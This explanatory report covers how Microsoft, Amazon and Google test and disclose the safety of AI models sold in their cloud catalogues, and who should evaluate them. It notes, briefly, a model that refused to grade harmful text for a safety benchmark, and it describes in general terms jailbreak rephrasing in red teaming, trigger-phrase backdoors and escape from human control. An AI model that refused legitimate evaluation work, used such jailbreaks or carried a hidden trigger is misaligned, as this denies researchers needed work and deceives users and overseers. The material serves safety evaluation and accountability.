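# Cloud Platforms as Safety Evaluators of the AI Models They Sell

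## How companies buy AI models through cloud platforms

Cloud platforms rent out computing power and software over the internet. The three largest in the United States are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Since about 2023, all three have also sold access to AI models, which are programs trained to answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks. They sell their own models and those of other firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Microsoft sells them through Microsoft Foundry, AWS through Amazon Bedrock and Google through its Model Garden.

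Some of these platforms test the models they sell and publish the results, and Microsoft ranks models by safety. No law gave the platforms this role, and a platform that tests another firm's model often sells a competing model of its own. Businesses may still rely on the results. How much they can rely on them depends partly on how the sale works, especially who runs the model and who can change its settings after the test.

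### The developer, the host and the buyer

A sale involves three roles. The developer is the company that trains the model (Microsoft and AWS usually write "model provider"). The host is the cloud company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. The buyer is the organisation that buys access and uses the model in its own product or work. One firm can be both developer and host, as Google is when it sells its Gemini models.

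AWS's blog post *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* shows one purchase screen by screen. Danilo Poccia, the AWS employee who wrote the post, acts as the buyer of Granite 3.0 2B Instruct, a language model for business use developed by IBM and hosted by AWS. Poccia opens the model catalogue, AWS's list of models for sale, and searches for IBM. Each model has its own page, and Granite's gives IBM's summary of the model, its price and some sample code. Poccia reads the price and legal notes, subscribes, accepts the recommended type of machine and leaves the other settings at their defaults. The model is running a few minutes later, and Poccia tests it by asking for some poetry.

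The buyer gets an endpoint, which is the address through which its software uses the hosted model, including the settings and filters attached to that address. The buyer still has to build the product. If a retailer wants an assistant to handle customers' messages, for example, its programmers write software that sends each message to the endpoint with instructions on how to reply. They also decide which company records the model may read and what happens to its answers. The product may need more than one model, although customers see only the assistant. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service assistant in which a fast, cheap model sorts incoming messages and a more capable one investigates complex complaints.

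Training largely determines what a model knows and which requests it tends to refuse, so the developer settles much of the model's behaviour before any cloud platform lists it. For most models in its catalogue, Microsoft also lets the developer set the licence terms and price and choose how buyers may run the model. The developer may have no control beyond this. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access, and AWS does not share buyers' inputs or the model's outputs with the developer.

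The host runs the machines and the endpoint, writes or arranges the catalogue page, chooses the default settings, and retires older models. For some models, Microsoft lets the buyer turn on automatic updates to a newer version. Hosts may also watch for misuse. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to use automated tools to look for breaches of its own terms or the developer's.

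The buyer picks the model, writes the instructions and supplies the data. It can also fine-tune certain models by training them further on its own examples. Along with these choices, the buyer takes on responsibility for the outcome. AWS makes buyers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. Microsoft lists four duties that stay with the customer whichever model it uses: obeying the law, reading the catalogue description and the developer's documents, choosing a model that suits the purpose, and taking suitable measures, such as filtering, to keep within Microsoft's rules of use. Testing the model is not on the list, though choosing a suitable one seems to require some testing.

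### Two ways of running a catalogue model

Many buyers pay per token (a word or a piece of a word), both for the tokens they send to the model and for the tokens it produces. The host runs the model on machines it manages, so the buyer can start with little more than an account and a few lines of code. Hosts call this arrangement "serverless" or a "managed API".

Buyers can instead rent machines on which the host installs a copy of the model. Microsoft calls this "managed compute" and charges for the machines' running time. Poccia bought Granite this way. On AWS, the buyer names the endpoint, chooses the number and type of machines and, for some models, accepts a licence agreement. AWS's *Deploy a model* lists a wait of 10 to 15 minutes. The buyer then pays a software fee to the developer and a hosting fee to AWS. IBM had set the software fee for Granite at zero.

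Two companies can choose the same language model from Microsoft's Foundry catalogue and end up with different protection, depending on how they buy it. If a company pays per token, Microsoft applies its own content filters by default. If it rents machines to run the model, the same filters are available, but the company has to connect them.

More hosts can offer a model if its weights are public. Weights, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any host can run it, and so can a buyer with suitable machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B is an example. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* lists it both as a managed API and as a model that buyers deploy themselves, and Microsoft and AWS also have it in their catalogues. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their most capable models, so a host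 needs an agreement with the developer to sell them.

A cloud company may also sell an AI product without hosting it in this sense. In November 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for companies, went on sale in the AWS Marketplace. Customers buy it through AWS but get the models and features directly from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026).

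### The size of the catalogues

Published counts of the models on sale differ, even within one company. Microsoft's documentation gave "over 1,900 models" in April 2026, while its live catalogue, *All AI models*, showed 11,251 in May. The lower figure is probably out of date, since Microsoft (2025) reported more than 1,800 models for 2024 and more than 10,000 by its Build conference in 2025. Most of the entries are partner models, which Microsoft sells under the terms of the developer or another third party. These partner models include hundreds of open models from Hugging Face, which runs a public library of them.

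AWS's catalogue is smaller. Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's work with resellers and other sales partners, said in an October 2026 interview that Bedrock had "over a hundred models" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). The actual number may be higher, because the post that announced Bedrock Marketplace counted more than 100 models there alone, in addition to Bedrock's general-purpose models. Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advertises more than 200 models. Microsoft says Foundry is used by developers at more than 80,000 businesses, including 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

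Leading models increasingly appear in several cloud catalogues. OpenAI's most capable models came to AWS in 2026, after a change in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft allowed wider distribution. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that they were coming to Google Cloud too. Fried reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026) that the agreement extended OpenAI's reach to customers of all three major US clouds. At first, Google invited only selected customers to a preview. They could use the models for development and internal testing but not in finished products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). A month later, Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, was still describing "a few pilots with a few customers" in an interview with Haranas.

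Kapase also explained why a developer with its own sales force wants to be in these catalogues. Large companies have already committed big budgets to a particular cloud, and their spending on models through its marketplace counts towards that commitment. On Google Cloud, the purchase also appears on the same invoice as everything else. These buyers have a good reason to choose from the catalogue of the cloud they already use, and if that cloud publishes safety scores, they will see those scores first.

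### Benchmarks, red teaming and guardrails

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Because every model is given the same questions, models can be ranked by their scores. A benchmark can become less reliable over time, since developers may train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. It also finds only the faults that its designers thought to test for.

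Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. If the model refuses a request, the red teamer can rephrase it, wrap it in a story or split it into harmless-looking parts. This can reveal faults nobody had listed in advance, but the results are harder to compare, because a model tested by a more skilled or patient attacker will look worse. Software can do part of the work. In April 2025 Microsoft launched an "AI red teaming agent". Sarah Bird, the company's head of responsible AI, said that users specify the risks and the difficulty of the attacks and the system runs the tests, according to Verdict (2025).

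Guardrails are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. On Foundry, the default filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft lets the buyer turn them off for any individual pay-per-token endpoint, during setup or later in its settings. A buyer can also go without filtering unintentionally, because software that reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API gets no filtering unless the buyer adds it. Anyone publishing a safety score should therefore say whether the model was tested with filters, since a model that gives harmful answers when tested alone may give far fewer behind a filter.

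### Why hosts are in a position to evaluate

A cloud platform can start testing models without being appointed as an evaluator, because it already runs a copy of every model it sells by the token. It can send a new model thousands of test prompts before listing it. Customers can also send prompts, but only once the model is on sale, and they have to pay for each one.

The host also owns the page where buyers compare models. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue includes a leaderboard and a comparison tool, and the pages for selected models have a tab for benchmark results. Buyers can see these scores while choosing a model, whereas a developer's own safety report may be a hundred pages long and on another website.

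Most buyers are poorly placed to evaluate models themselves. AWS called finding and evaluating specialised models "challenging and costly", though in a post advertising a solution. Trying a second chat model on a few ordinary tasks is now quick, because one of Bedrock's interfaces lets a buyer switch models by changing a single parameter. Safety testing takes more work, because somebody has to collect harmful prompts, run them through each candidate, judge the answers and repeat the exercise when the model or its settings change. A large bank may employ people for this, but the retailer with the customer-service assistant probably does not, and it seems likely that few buyers of any size do it for more than a handful of models.

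Microsoft's safety ranking is the clearest example of a host filling that gap. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company would add a "safety" category to the Foundry leaderboard, which until then had ranked models by quality, cost and throughput (how much text a model can process in a given time). The leaderboard covered models from several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Verdict, Bird wanted customers to be able to "just directly shop and understand" what the models can do. Microsoft had no global standard for AI safety testing to adopt, so it chose the tests itself, beginning with one benchmark for implicit hate speech and another for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

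## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google check before selling a model

A cloud company can run three kinds of check before it lists a model. A security scan looks for malicious code in the model's files. In a safety evaluation, the company sends prompts to the running model and examines the answers, for example to see whether it gives instructions for making a weapon. A legal or policy review checks whether the model and its likely uses comply with the law, the licence and the company's own rules. A model can pass one check and fail another. For example, its files may contain no malware, but it may still write hate speech on request.

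Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly. In April 2026 it stated that it had not evaluated the others, which make up most of its catalogue. Amazon and Google have each published a framework for testing their own most advanced models, but neither is known to publish safety scores for the models it sells from other firms.

### Microsoft's two tiers

Microsoft divides the Foundry catalogue into models it sells directly, under its own product terms and with its own support, and partner models, which make up most of the catalogue.

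The clearest statement about testing is in Microsoft's April 2026 transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluation tools. Microsoft uses transparency notes to explain how its AI products work and where their limits lie. In this one, it wrote that it had evaluated the models it sells directly based on its Responsible AI standards, which are its internal rules for building and releasing AI. All other models, such as Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A bank that picks Anthropic's Claude from the Foundry catalogue therefore depends on Anthropic's testing and its own, even though it buys the model through its Microsoft account.

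Models from the same developer can be in different tiers, so buyers have to look up the exact model. Microsoft's terms for directly sold models cover certain Llama models, which Meta develops, but in May 2026 Microsoft's list of partner and community models also included Llama models, among them Llama 4 Scout.

That list also contained five of Microsoft's own Phi models. The disclaimer is probably loosely drafted and aimed at other firms' models. Read literally, it would mean that Microsoft had not evaluated models it built itself, which is unlikely because Microsoft applies its AI governance programme to every model it develops.

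Microsoft's disclaimer probably still applied to Claude in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In June 2026 Microsoft classed Claude as a partner model and a "Non-Microsoft Product", which customers bought through the Azure Marketplace. Later that month Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry and hosted on Azure. Anthropic still operates the model there, processes customers' data and is responsible for the level of service. The announcement covered billing, access controls and data location, but did not mention a Microsoft safety evaluation of Claude. Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Nothing suggests that Microsoft had begun evaluating partner models by then, but the disclaimer's wording may have changed since April.

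Microsoft advises buyers in both tiers to run their own risk and safety evaluations. It does not offer its own review as a substitute, even for the models it has evaluated.

### What Microsoft's evaluation involves

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires staff to identify, measure and reduce the risks of a model or product before release. Microsoft says less about how it applies the Standard to models from other developers. Its catalogue documentation does not list the tests required for models that Microsoft sells directly, or the results that would exclude a model. Microsoft does promise documentation and transparency reports on each model's risks, safeguards and limitations.

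Some models also have scores on the safety leaderboard. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) presented the leaderboard as an aid to choosing a model and did not describe the scores as a condition of sale. Liu also warned that no single public benchmark covers every aspect of safety.

Microsoft has described its testing in most detail for models it built itself. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers two of them, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate images from text. The testers first tried MAI-Image-1 without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images, especially in response to prompts written to get around its safety training. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, tried a set of hostile prompts, and added detectors for the borderline images that still came through. They next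 ran a public benchmark. Finally, they made the filters stricter about images of children, accepting that this would block some harmless requests.

For MAI-Image-2, staff also manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. Before the model went on Foundry, the team added more filters in response to a central evaluation. The team had tested the first model both with and without filters, so it could tell which problems came from the model and which the filters caught.

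In this case, the developer was testing its own product, with full access to the training data and the people who built it. A directly sold model from DeepSeek or Mistral may not go through the same steps.

Microsoft conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. For these reviews, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. Specialists also looked at more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that help decide who gets healthcare first. These totals cover products and features across the company, so they are not a count of catalogue models.

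Microsoft has a separate procedure for the most severe risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, tracks five dangerous capabilities:

- helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out serious cyberattacks
- doing expert-level work without supervision, including AI research
- escaping human control
- manipulating people on a large scale

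Microsoft first tests a model on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough to count as a frontier model, Microsoft then tests it for dangerous capabilities and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. It can release a model rated low or medium if it applies appropriate safeguards. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test the model again, and it can release the model only if the rating falls to medium or low.

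The framework covers "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". It also covers another firm's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The framework does not list selling another firm's model unchanged as a trigger. One sentence does require the first round of benchmarks for "any model" that falls under frontier AI laws, such as the EU AI Act, but those laws mainly place duties on developers, so the sentence most likely refers to Microsoft's own models.

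For the most capable partner models, published evidence about dangerous capabilities has to come mainly from the developer. On its Claude page, Microsoft refers readers to Anthropic's safety reports for guidance on using the Mythos models responsibly.

### The change of wording between 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has also changed how it describes the evaluation of models it sells directly. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Explore Azure AI Foundry Models* said these models had "undergone rigorous evaluation" and listed "adherence to Microsoft's Responsible AI standards" and "extensive performance benchmarking and validation" among their characteristics.

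By April 2026, Microsoft stated more plainly on the corresponding page that it "has evaluated these models". It now described the models as "subject to internal review based on" the standards. Microsoft had removed the 2025 page's line about benchmarking and added the list of duties that stay with the customer and a line about documentation.

A buyer could have quoted the word "adherence" on the 2025 page as Microsoft's assurance that a model met its standards. The 2026 page's phrase, "internal review," supports only the claim that Microsoft reviewed the model, whatever the reviewers found.

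The change may mean only that Microsoft edited one page before the other. A related page, still online in June 2026, kept both "rigorous evaluation" and "adherence", and neither page gives a reason for the difference. Microsoft also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard during the same year, so a model reviewed in early 2025 and another reviewed in mid-2026 may have faced different requirements, even where the catalogue describes them in the same words. Until the pages agree, a careful buyer would rely only on the weaker wording.

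### Why Copilot Studio is different

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft tool that requires little programming to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Microsoft makes a broader promise there than in Foundry. *More choice, more flexibility*, Microsoft's announcement that it was adding xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, stated that every model in Copilot Studio goes through "security, safety, and quality evaluations" before rollout. Copilot Studio already included Anthropic's models, the same family that Microsoft said it had not evaluated for Foundry.

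Both statements can be true. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft supplies much of the product around the model, and its Responsible AI Standard covers applications that use other firms' models. In Foundry, the buyer builds the application. Microsoft may therefore test Claude with Copilot Studio's instructions and filters without evaluating Claude as sold in Foundry. Copilot Studio and Foundry may also offer different versions of a model.

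A Foundry customer would still want to see the Copilot Studio results, since they might reveal a weakness both products share. The announcement included no results, test names or pass marks.

Microsoft evaluated Grok 4.1 Fast even though the model ran outside Microsoft's environment and customers used it under xAI's terms, so outside hosting and another company's terms do not explain why Microsoft has not evaluated Foundry's partner models. The most likely reason is scale, because Copilot Studio offers a short list of models and Foundry offers thousands. Scale would explain why Microsoft does not test every small model from Hugging Face, but it is a less convincing explanation for Claude, which Microsoft promotes heavily and says it already evaluates for another product.

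### Security scans of model files

A model is software, so an attacker can hide malware in it. In March 2025 Microsoft described four checks it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release. It scans the files for malicious code. It looks for both publicly known and new security flaws. It checks for backdoors, such as a hidden ability to run an attacker's code or contact an outside computer. And it examines the model's internal parts for signs of tampering or corruption.

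The catalogue page shows which models Microsoft has scanned, so a buyer can check before signing up. Microsoft went further with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that drew much attention in early 2025. Microsoft's specialists studied the source code, and red teams attacked the system. The catalogue had no label for this deeper review at the time.

These scans protect the buyer's systems and Microsoft's own. Microsoft also runs models inside virtual machines (walled-off computers simulated in software) and treats whatever runs in them as potentially hostile. A malware scan does not test what the model will tell a user. Microsoft's examples of backdoors were in software, but a developer or an attacker can also train a backdoor into the model itself, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then changes its answers. A search for malicious code would not reveal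 this. Microsoft reported in 2026 that its red team had deepened its expertise in detecting backdoors in open-weight language models, but it did not describe this as a routine check for the catalogue.

Microsoft acknowledged that "no scans can detect all malicious action" and advised customers to base their trust mainly on their own opinion of the developer, and only partly on intermediaries such as Microsoft. This advice is reasonable when the developer is a well-known company, but harder to follow when a stranger has uploaded the model to a public library. Such models are also the least likely to count as high-visibility.

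In the same post, Microsoft said that it hosted all Foundry models itself, with no connection to their developers while the models were running. That assurance is now out of date, because Anthropic has operated Claude on Azure since June 2026.

### Licences, access and certificates

Legal checks mostly determine who may use a model and under which rules. The developer's conditions can still apply when a customer buys directly from Microsoft. For example, Microsoft sells Grok directly in Foundry but requires customers to follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI has the right to enforce itself.

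Developers may also control access. Microsoft lists the Mythos models in Foundry, but Anthropic alone decides which customers may use them and prioritizes defensive cybersecurity work. In Copilot Studio, the buyer has some control, since Grok 4.1 Fast stays off until the customer's administrator turns it on. At launch, it was available only to users in the United States.

Microsoft also holds a certificate covering Foundry Models under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard concerns an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, so the certificate is some evidence that Microsoft has an orderly way of handling AI risks. It does not certify any model in the catalogue and is not a safety result for a partner model.

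### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's published safety testing concentrates on its own models. Its February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework commits it to testing its frontier models for three dangerous capabilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon has published results under this framework for its Nova Premier model. The framework does not cover a model from Anthropic or OpenAI merely because Amazon sells it through Bedrock.

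It is unclear whether AWS tests the behaviour of other firms' models before listing them. AWS is not known to publish a safety ranking like Microsoft's, or a general statement of which third-party models it has evaluated. Poccia's walk-through of buying IBM's Granite included no safety score from AWS.

AWS may well test models privately before adding them, even though it doesn't say so. But private tests do little to help a buyer choose between two models. Microsoft's disclaimer is less reassuring than saying nothing, but more useful, because a Foundry customer who reads it knows that the model still needs to be evaluated.

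### Google Cloud

Google's 2025 documentation for Model Garden, its model catalogue, describes security checks that depend on where a model comes from. Google says it scans the software packages that run the models for known flaws. It also scans the model files of featured partners to confirm that they are authentic. For models from Hugging Face, it relies on scans by Hugging Face and that company's security contractors.

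Google blocks models that those scans flag as unsafe. Customers can still run models flagged as only suspicious, but Google marks these and advises customers to review them thoroughly first. Unlike the three clouds, Hugging Face accepts uploads from the public and scans the files afterwards. A cloud company that imports part of Hugging Face's library may therefore take in models that nobody chose for their safety.

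These are checks on files. Google's published testing for dangerous behaviour falls under the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. That framework covers Google's own frontier models, such as Gemini, and is not a procedure for admitting other firms' models to Model Garden. Google, too, is not known to publish safety scores that would let a customer compare Gemini with the Claude or Mistral models in the same catalogue.

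### The hosts compared

| Host and models covered | Tests run | Results published | Duties left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, directly sold models | Internal review based on Responsible AI standards; security scans of high-visibility models | Model documentation; leaderboard scores for some models; scan label on the catalogue page | Obey the law, read the documents, choose a suitable model, apply safeguards and run own safety evaluation |
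| Microsoft Foundry, partner models | No Microsoft evaluation, according to the April 2026 note; security scans possible for high-visibility models | Mainly the developer's own reports; scan label where it applies | The same, with no Microsoft evaluation to draw on |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, all models | Security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout | No results in the Grok 4.1 Fast announcement | For Grok, decide whether to turn it on and accept xAI's terms |
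| Amazon Bedrock, other firms' models | Unclear; Amazon's frontier framework covers only its own models | No safety ranking known | Answer for what users put in and for the content they generate |
| Google Cloud Model Garden, other firms' models | Security scans, partly by Hugging Face (2025); safety evaluation unclear | Warnings on suspicious files; no safety ranking known | Review suspicious models before running them |

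## Four views on who should test models for buyers

Most of the models on sale have no published safety score from the host. There are four main views on who should test them, and most writers hold more than one. Some people want the host to test more models, and some want evaluators who earn nothing from the sale to do it. Others want each buyer to test the product it builds, or would leave testing with the developer under the supervision of a public authority.

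### The host should test

A host can test every model it sells with the same questions, settings and scoring rule. Developers' own reports seldom allow that comparison. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) checked whether anyone had reported results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks, and found many gaps. Developers that did report safety results generally used a narrow set of tests that differed from one company to the next, so a buyer comparing two reports may find no test in common.

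Testing once for everybody is also cheaper. If a hundred businesses are considering the same model, sharing one set of results could save ninety-nine repeat tests. Sarah Bird has stressed that good evaluation takes significant investment, according to Verdict, and few buyers would make that investment alone.

Microsoft also presents its scores as a way to help buyers choose a model. Liu describes a chart that plots each model's quality against its attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A buyer can look for the safest model that is good enough for the job, or set a safety limit and take the highest-quality model within it. Liu expected the ranking to be especially useful in healthcare, education and finance.

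The host can also refuse to sell a model that does badly. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments have cloud companies use a similar power over their customers. They compare cloud companies with banks, which check customers' identities and look into suspicious payments, and with airlines, which keep passenger records and turn away people who break security rules. In their scheme, a cloud company would protect its data centres, keep records of who uses very large amounts of computing power, and check that those customers follow the rules on AI. It could cut off any that did not, for example by refusing to run a model that lacked a required licence.

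This proposal only partly supports host testing. Heim and colleagues focus mainly on customers who rent hardware to train or run the most advanced models. They exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, though they add that the same powers could help governments that wanted to regulate those services. They also found that a cloud company could not yet tell whether a customer had run a particular evaluation without seeing the customer's code and data. A catalogue host can avoid that problem by running the evaluation itself. But Heim and colleagues mostly want cloud companies to check compliance with a regulator's rules, which is a smaller job than deciding how safe a model is.

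In *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied three companies that have had to make that kind of decision. Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai all let users upload models for others to download. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, uploaded a model to Hugging Face that he had trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy to try. Staff later blocked access completely.

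Gorwa and Veale concluded that marketplaces "cannot - and should not" try to analyse every model for every harm by themselves. They saw little evidence that software could easily take over the serious analysis and expected the marketplaces to need outside help.

Supporters of host testing can reply that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have far more money than these firms, one of which, Civitai, reportedly had fewer than ten employees. A cloud company could also test the few dozen models that most buyers choose and mark the rest as untested. Microsoft's two tiers already work roughly like this, except that Claude, one of the best-known models in the catalogue, is among the untested models.

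But money does not settle which harms should count or how bad a score should keep a model out. A cloud that refuses to offer an open-weight model may also achieve little, because buyers may be able to get it from another cloud. In 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed copies of DeepNude, a program that makes fake nude pictures of women, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in 2023.

### Evaluators with no stake in the sale should test

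An evaluator can compare models without selling them. Kaiyom and colleagues ran 24 models from nine developers on the same five benchmarks and published the scores. They warned that good results could not establish that a model was safe, because the tests did not cover every risk. A host's scores have the same limitation, and the host also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a business partner or someone the partner hires checks it, usually for compliance with a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks it. Microsoft's tests of its own image models were first-party. Its tests of models it sells under agreements with other developers are closest to second-party, so a buyer should not read Microsoft's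 leaderboard as an independent audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for third-party audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Businesses and government agencies would rely on shared audits instead of each having to evaluate the models from scratch. The auditors would see confidential material, such as training records and the inner workings of the model, and could interview staff. Brundage and colleagues think this access is essential because public information seldom shows exactly how a developer ran a test or whether it withheld a bad result.

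The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and do not consider the top two feasible yet. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from growing demand for audits.

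An auditor from outside the company may still not be independent. Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other industries on what happens when the audited company chooses or pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common fund than when it came from the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In a similar case in AI, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit on such terms may be no different in practice from a company checking itself.

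Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as a US board has done for the auditors of public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but have not settled on one, which is a large gap given the evidence from the randomised trial.

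Even a fully independent evaluator may be of little use to a buyer if it can't publish its findings. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had released results for five models without naming them. METR and Apollo Research had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but outsiders could not confirm the results.

Independent evaluators may also rely on tools made by the companies they evaluate. Kaiyom and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to grade the answers on four of the five benchmarks, although both models were in the ranking. They had tried other graders, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often refused to grade harmful text. The results show no obvious sign of bias towards OpenAI's or Meta's models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

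The audit plan would also cover only some of the models buyers can choose from. It is meant for models within about a year of the best available, and mainly for those whose weights are not public, which leaves out most of Microsoft's catalogue. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss audits of companies that only deploy other firms' models, so a buyer could not learn from an audit of OpenAI under this plan whether AWS had set up its endpoint for an OpenAI model safely.

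### The buyer should test

Hosts and auditors usually do not know what the buyer will build. Kaiyom and colleagues give the example of a test prompt asking for an email to persuade a woman called Laura Smith to click on a link. The email is part of a fraud if the link installs malware, but a reminder if it leads to her dentist's booking page. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a test of the model alone cannot distinguish them. The company that builds the product knows who will use it, where its links lead and what happens to its answers.

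Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) gave this view its best-known slogan in the title of their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. They argue that AI researchers and companies assume safety is a property of the model, and that this is why companies spend so much on red teaming before release.

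*Safe for Whom?* (2025) applies a similar argument to benchmarks. Most safety tests send a prompt to a model and judge the answer without considering who is asking or through what product. Their scores often fail to predict how safe a system is in practice. For example, detailed information about drug doses may help a hospital pharmacist but be dangerous in a chat service for teenagers.

Official guidance supports this view. *Beyond Her* (2026), a paper on AI companions, reports that the US standards agency NIST emphasises testing in realistic conditions and watching for new risks afterwards. Microsoft also tells its customers to run their own evaluations.

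Microsoft sells a tool in Foundry that tests the buyer's whole application. The buyer supplies the address of its product, and one copy of GPT-4o, which Microsoft has trained further for the purpose, sends the product hostile prompts. A second copy labels the answers, for example by rating violent content from very low to high. The buyer can then calculate the share of answers that exceed a level it has chosen. For a retailer with a customer-service assistant, this is much easier than collecting harmful prompts by hand.

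Microsoft acknowledges that the tool works best in English, that buyers can do little to customise it, and that its tests for hateful content cover some groups defined by gender, race or nationality but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft compared the tool's labels with those of human reviewers and found close agreement on sexual content and self-harm, but less on violence and hate. It tells buyers to have people review the results and not to rely on the tool alone. The retailer therefore still needs somebody who can judge whether the answers are acceptable.

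Some risks are also too difficult for almost any buyer to assess. A retailer that uses a model to answer questions about deliveries has neither the expertise to find out whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent nor much reason to try. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, addresses this general point in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

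Asking buyers to test could also lead developers to test less. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a method for testing finished applications and warns of this side effect. The method is meant to supplement developers' own evaluations, which should stay as rigorous as before. Supporters of buyer testing can agree and still argue that no earlier test replaces a test of the finished product. That narrower claim is hard to dispute, but a buyer choosing a model has no finished product to test yet, so it still needs someone else's evidence.

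### The developer should test under public supervision

A developer can retrain a model to correct a serious fault for every future buyer, whereas a buyer that finds one can add a filter, rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. The developer also knows what the training data contained and can test the model before anyone else has access to it. Brundage and colleagues direct their audits at developers partly because one improvement to a model can benefit the many products that depend on it. The EU AI Act also places the main duties for general-purpose models on their developers.

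Supporters of this view generally still want developers to be supervised. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the most prominent supporters, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

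Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Each developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A public system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one.

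Such a system would deal with one of the two problems that Raji and colleagues identified, the developer's choice of auditor. It may not deal with the other, payment, because a developer that hires the evaluator presumably also pays the fee, and the randomised trial suggests that this matters.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

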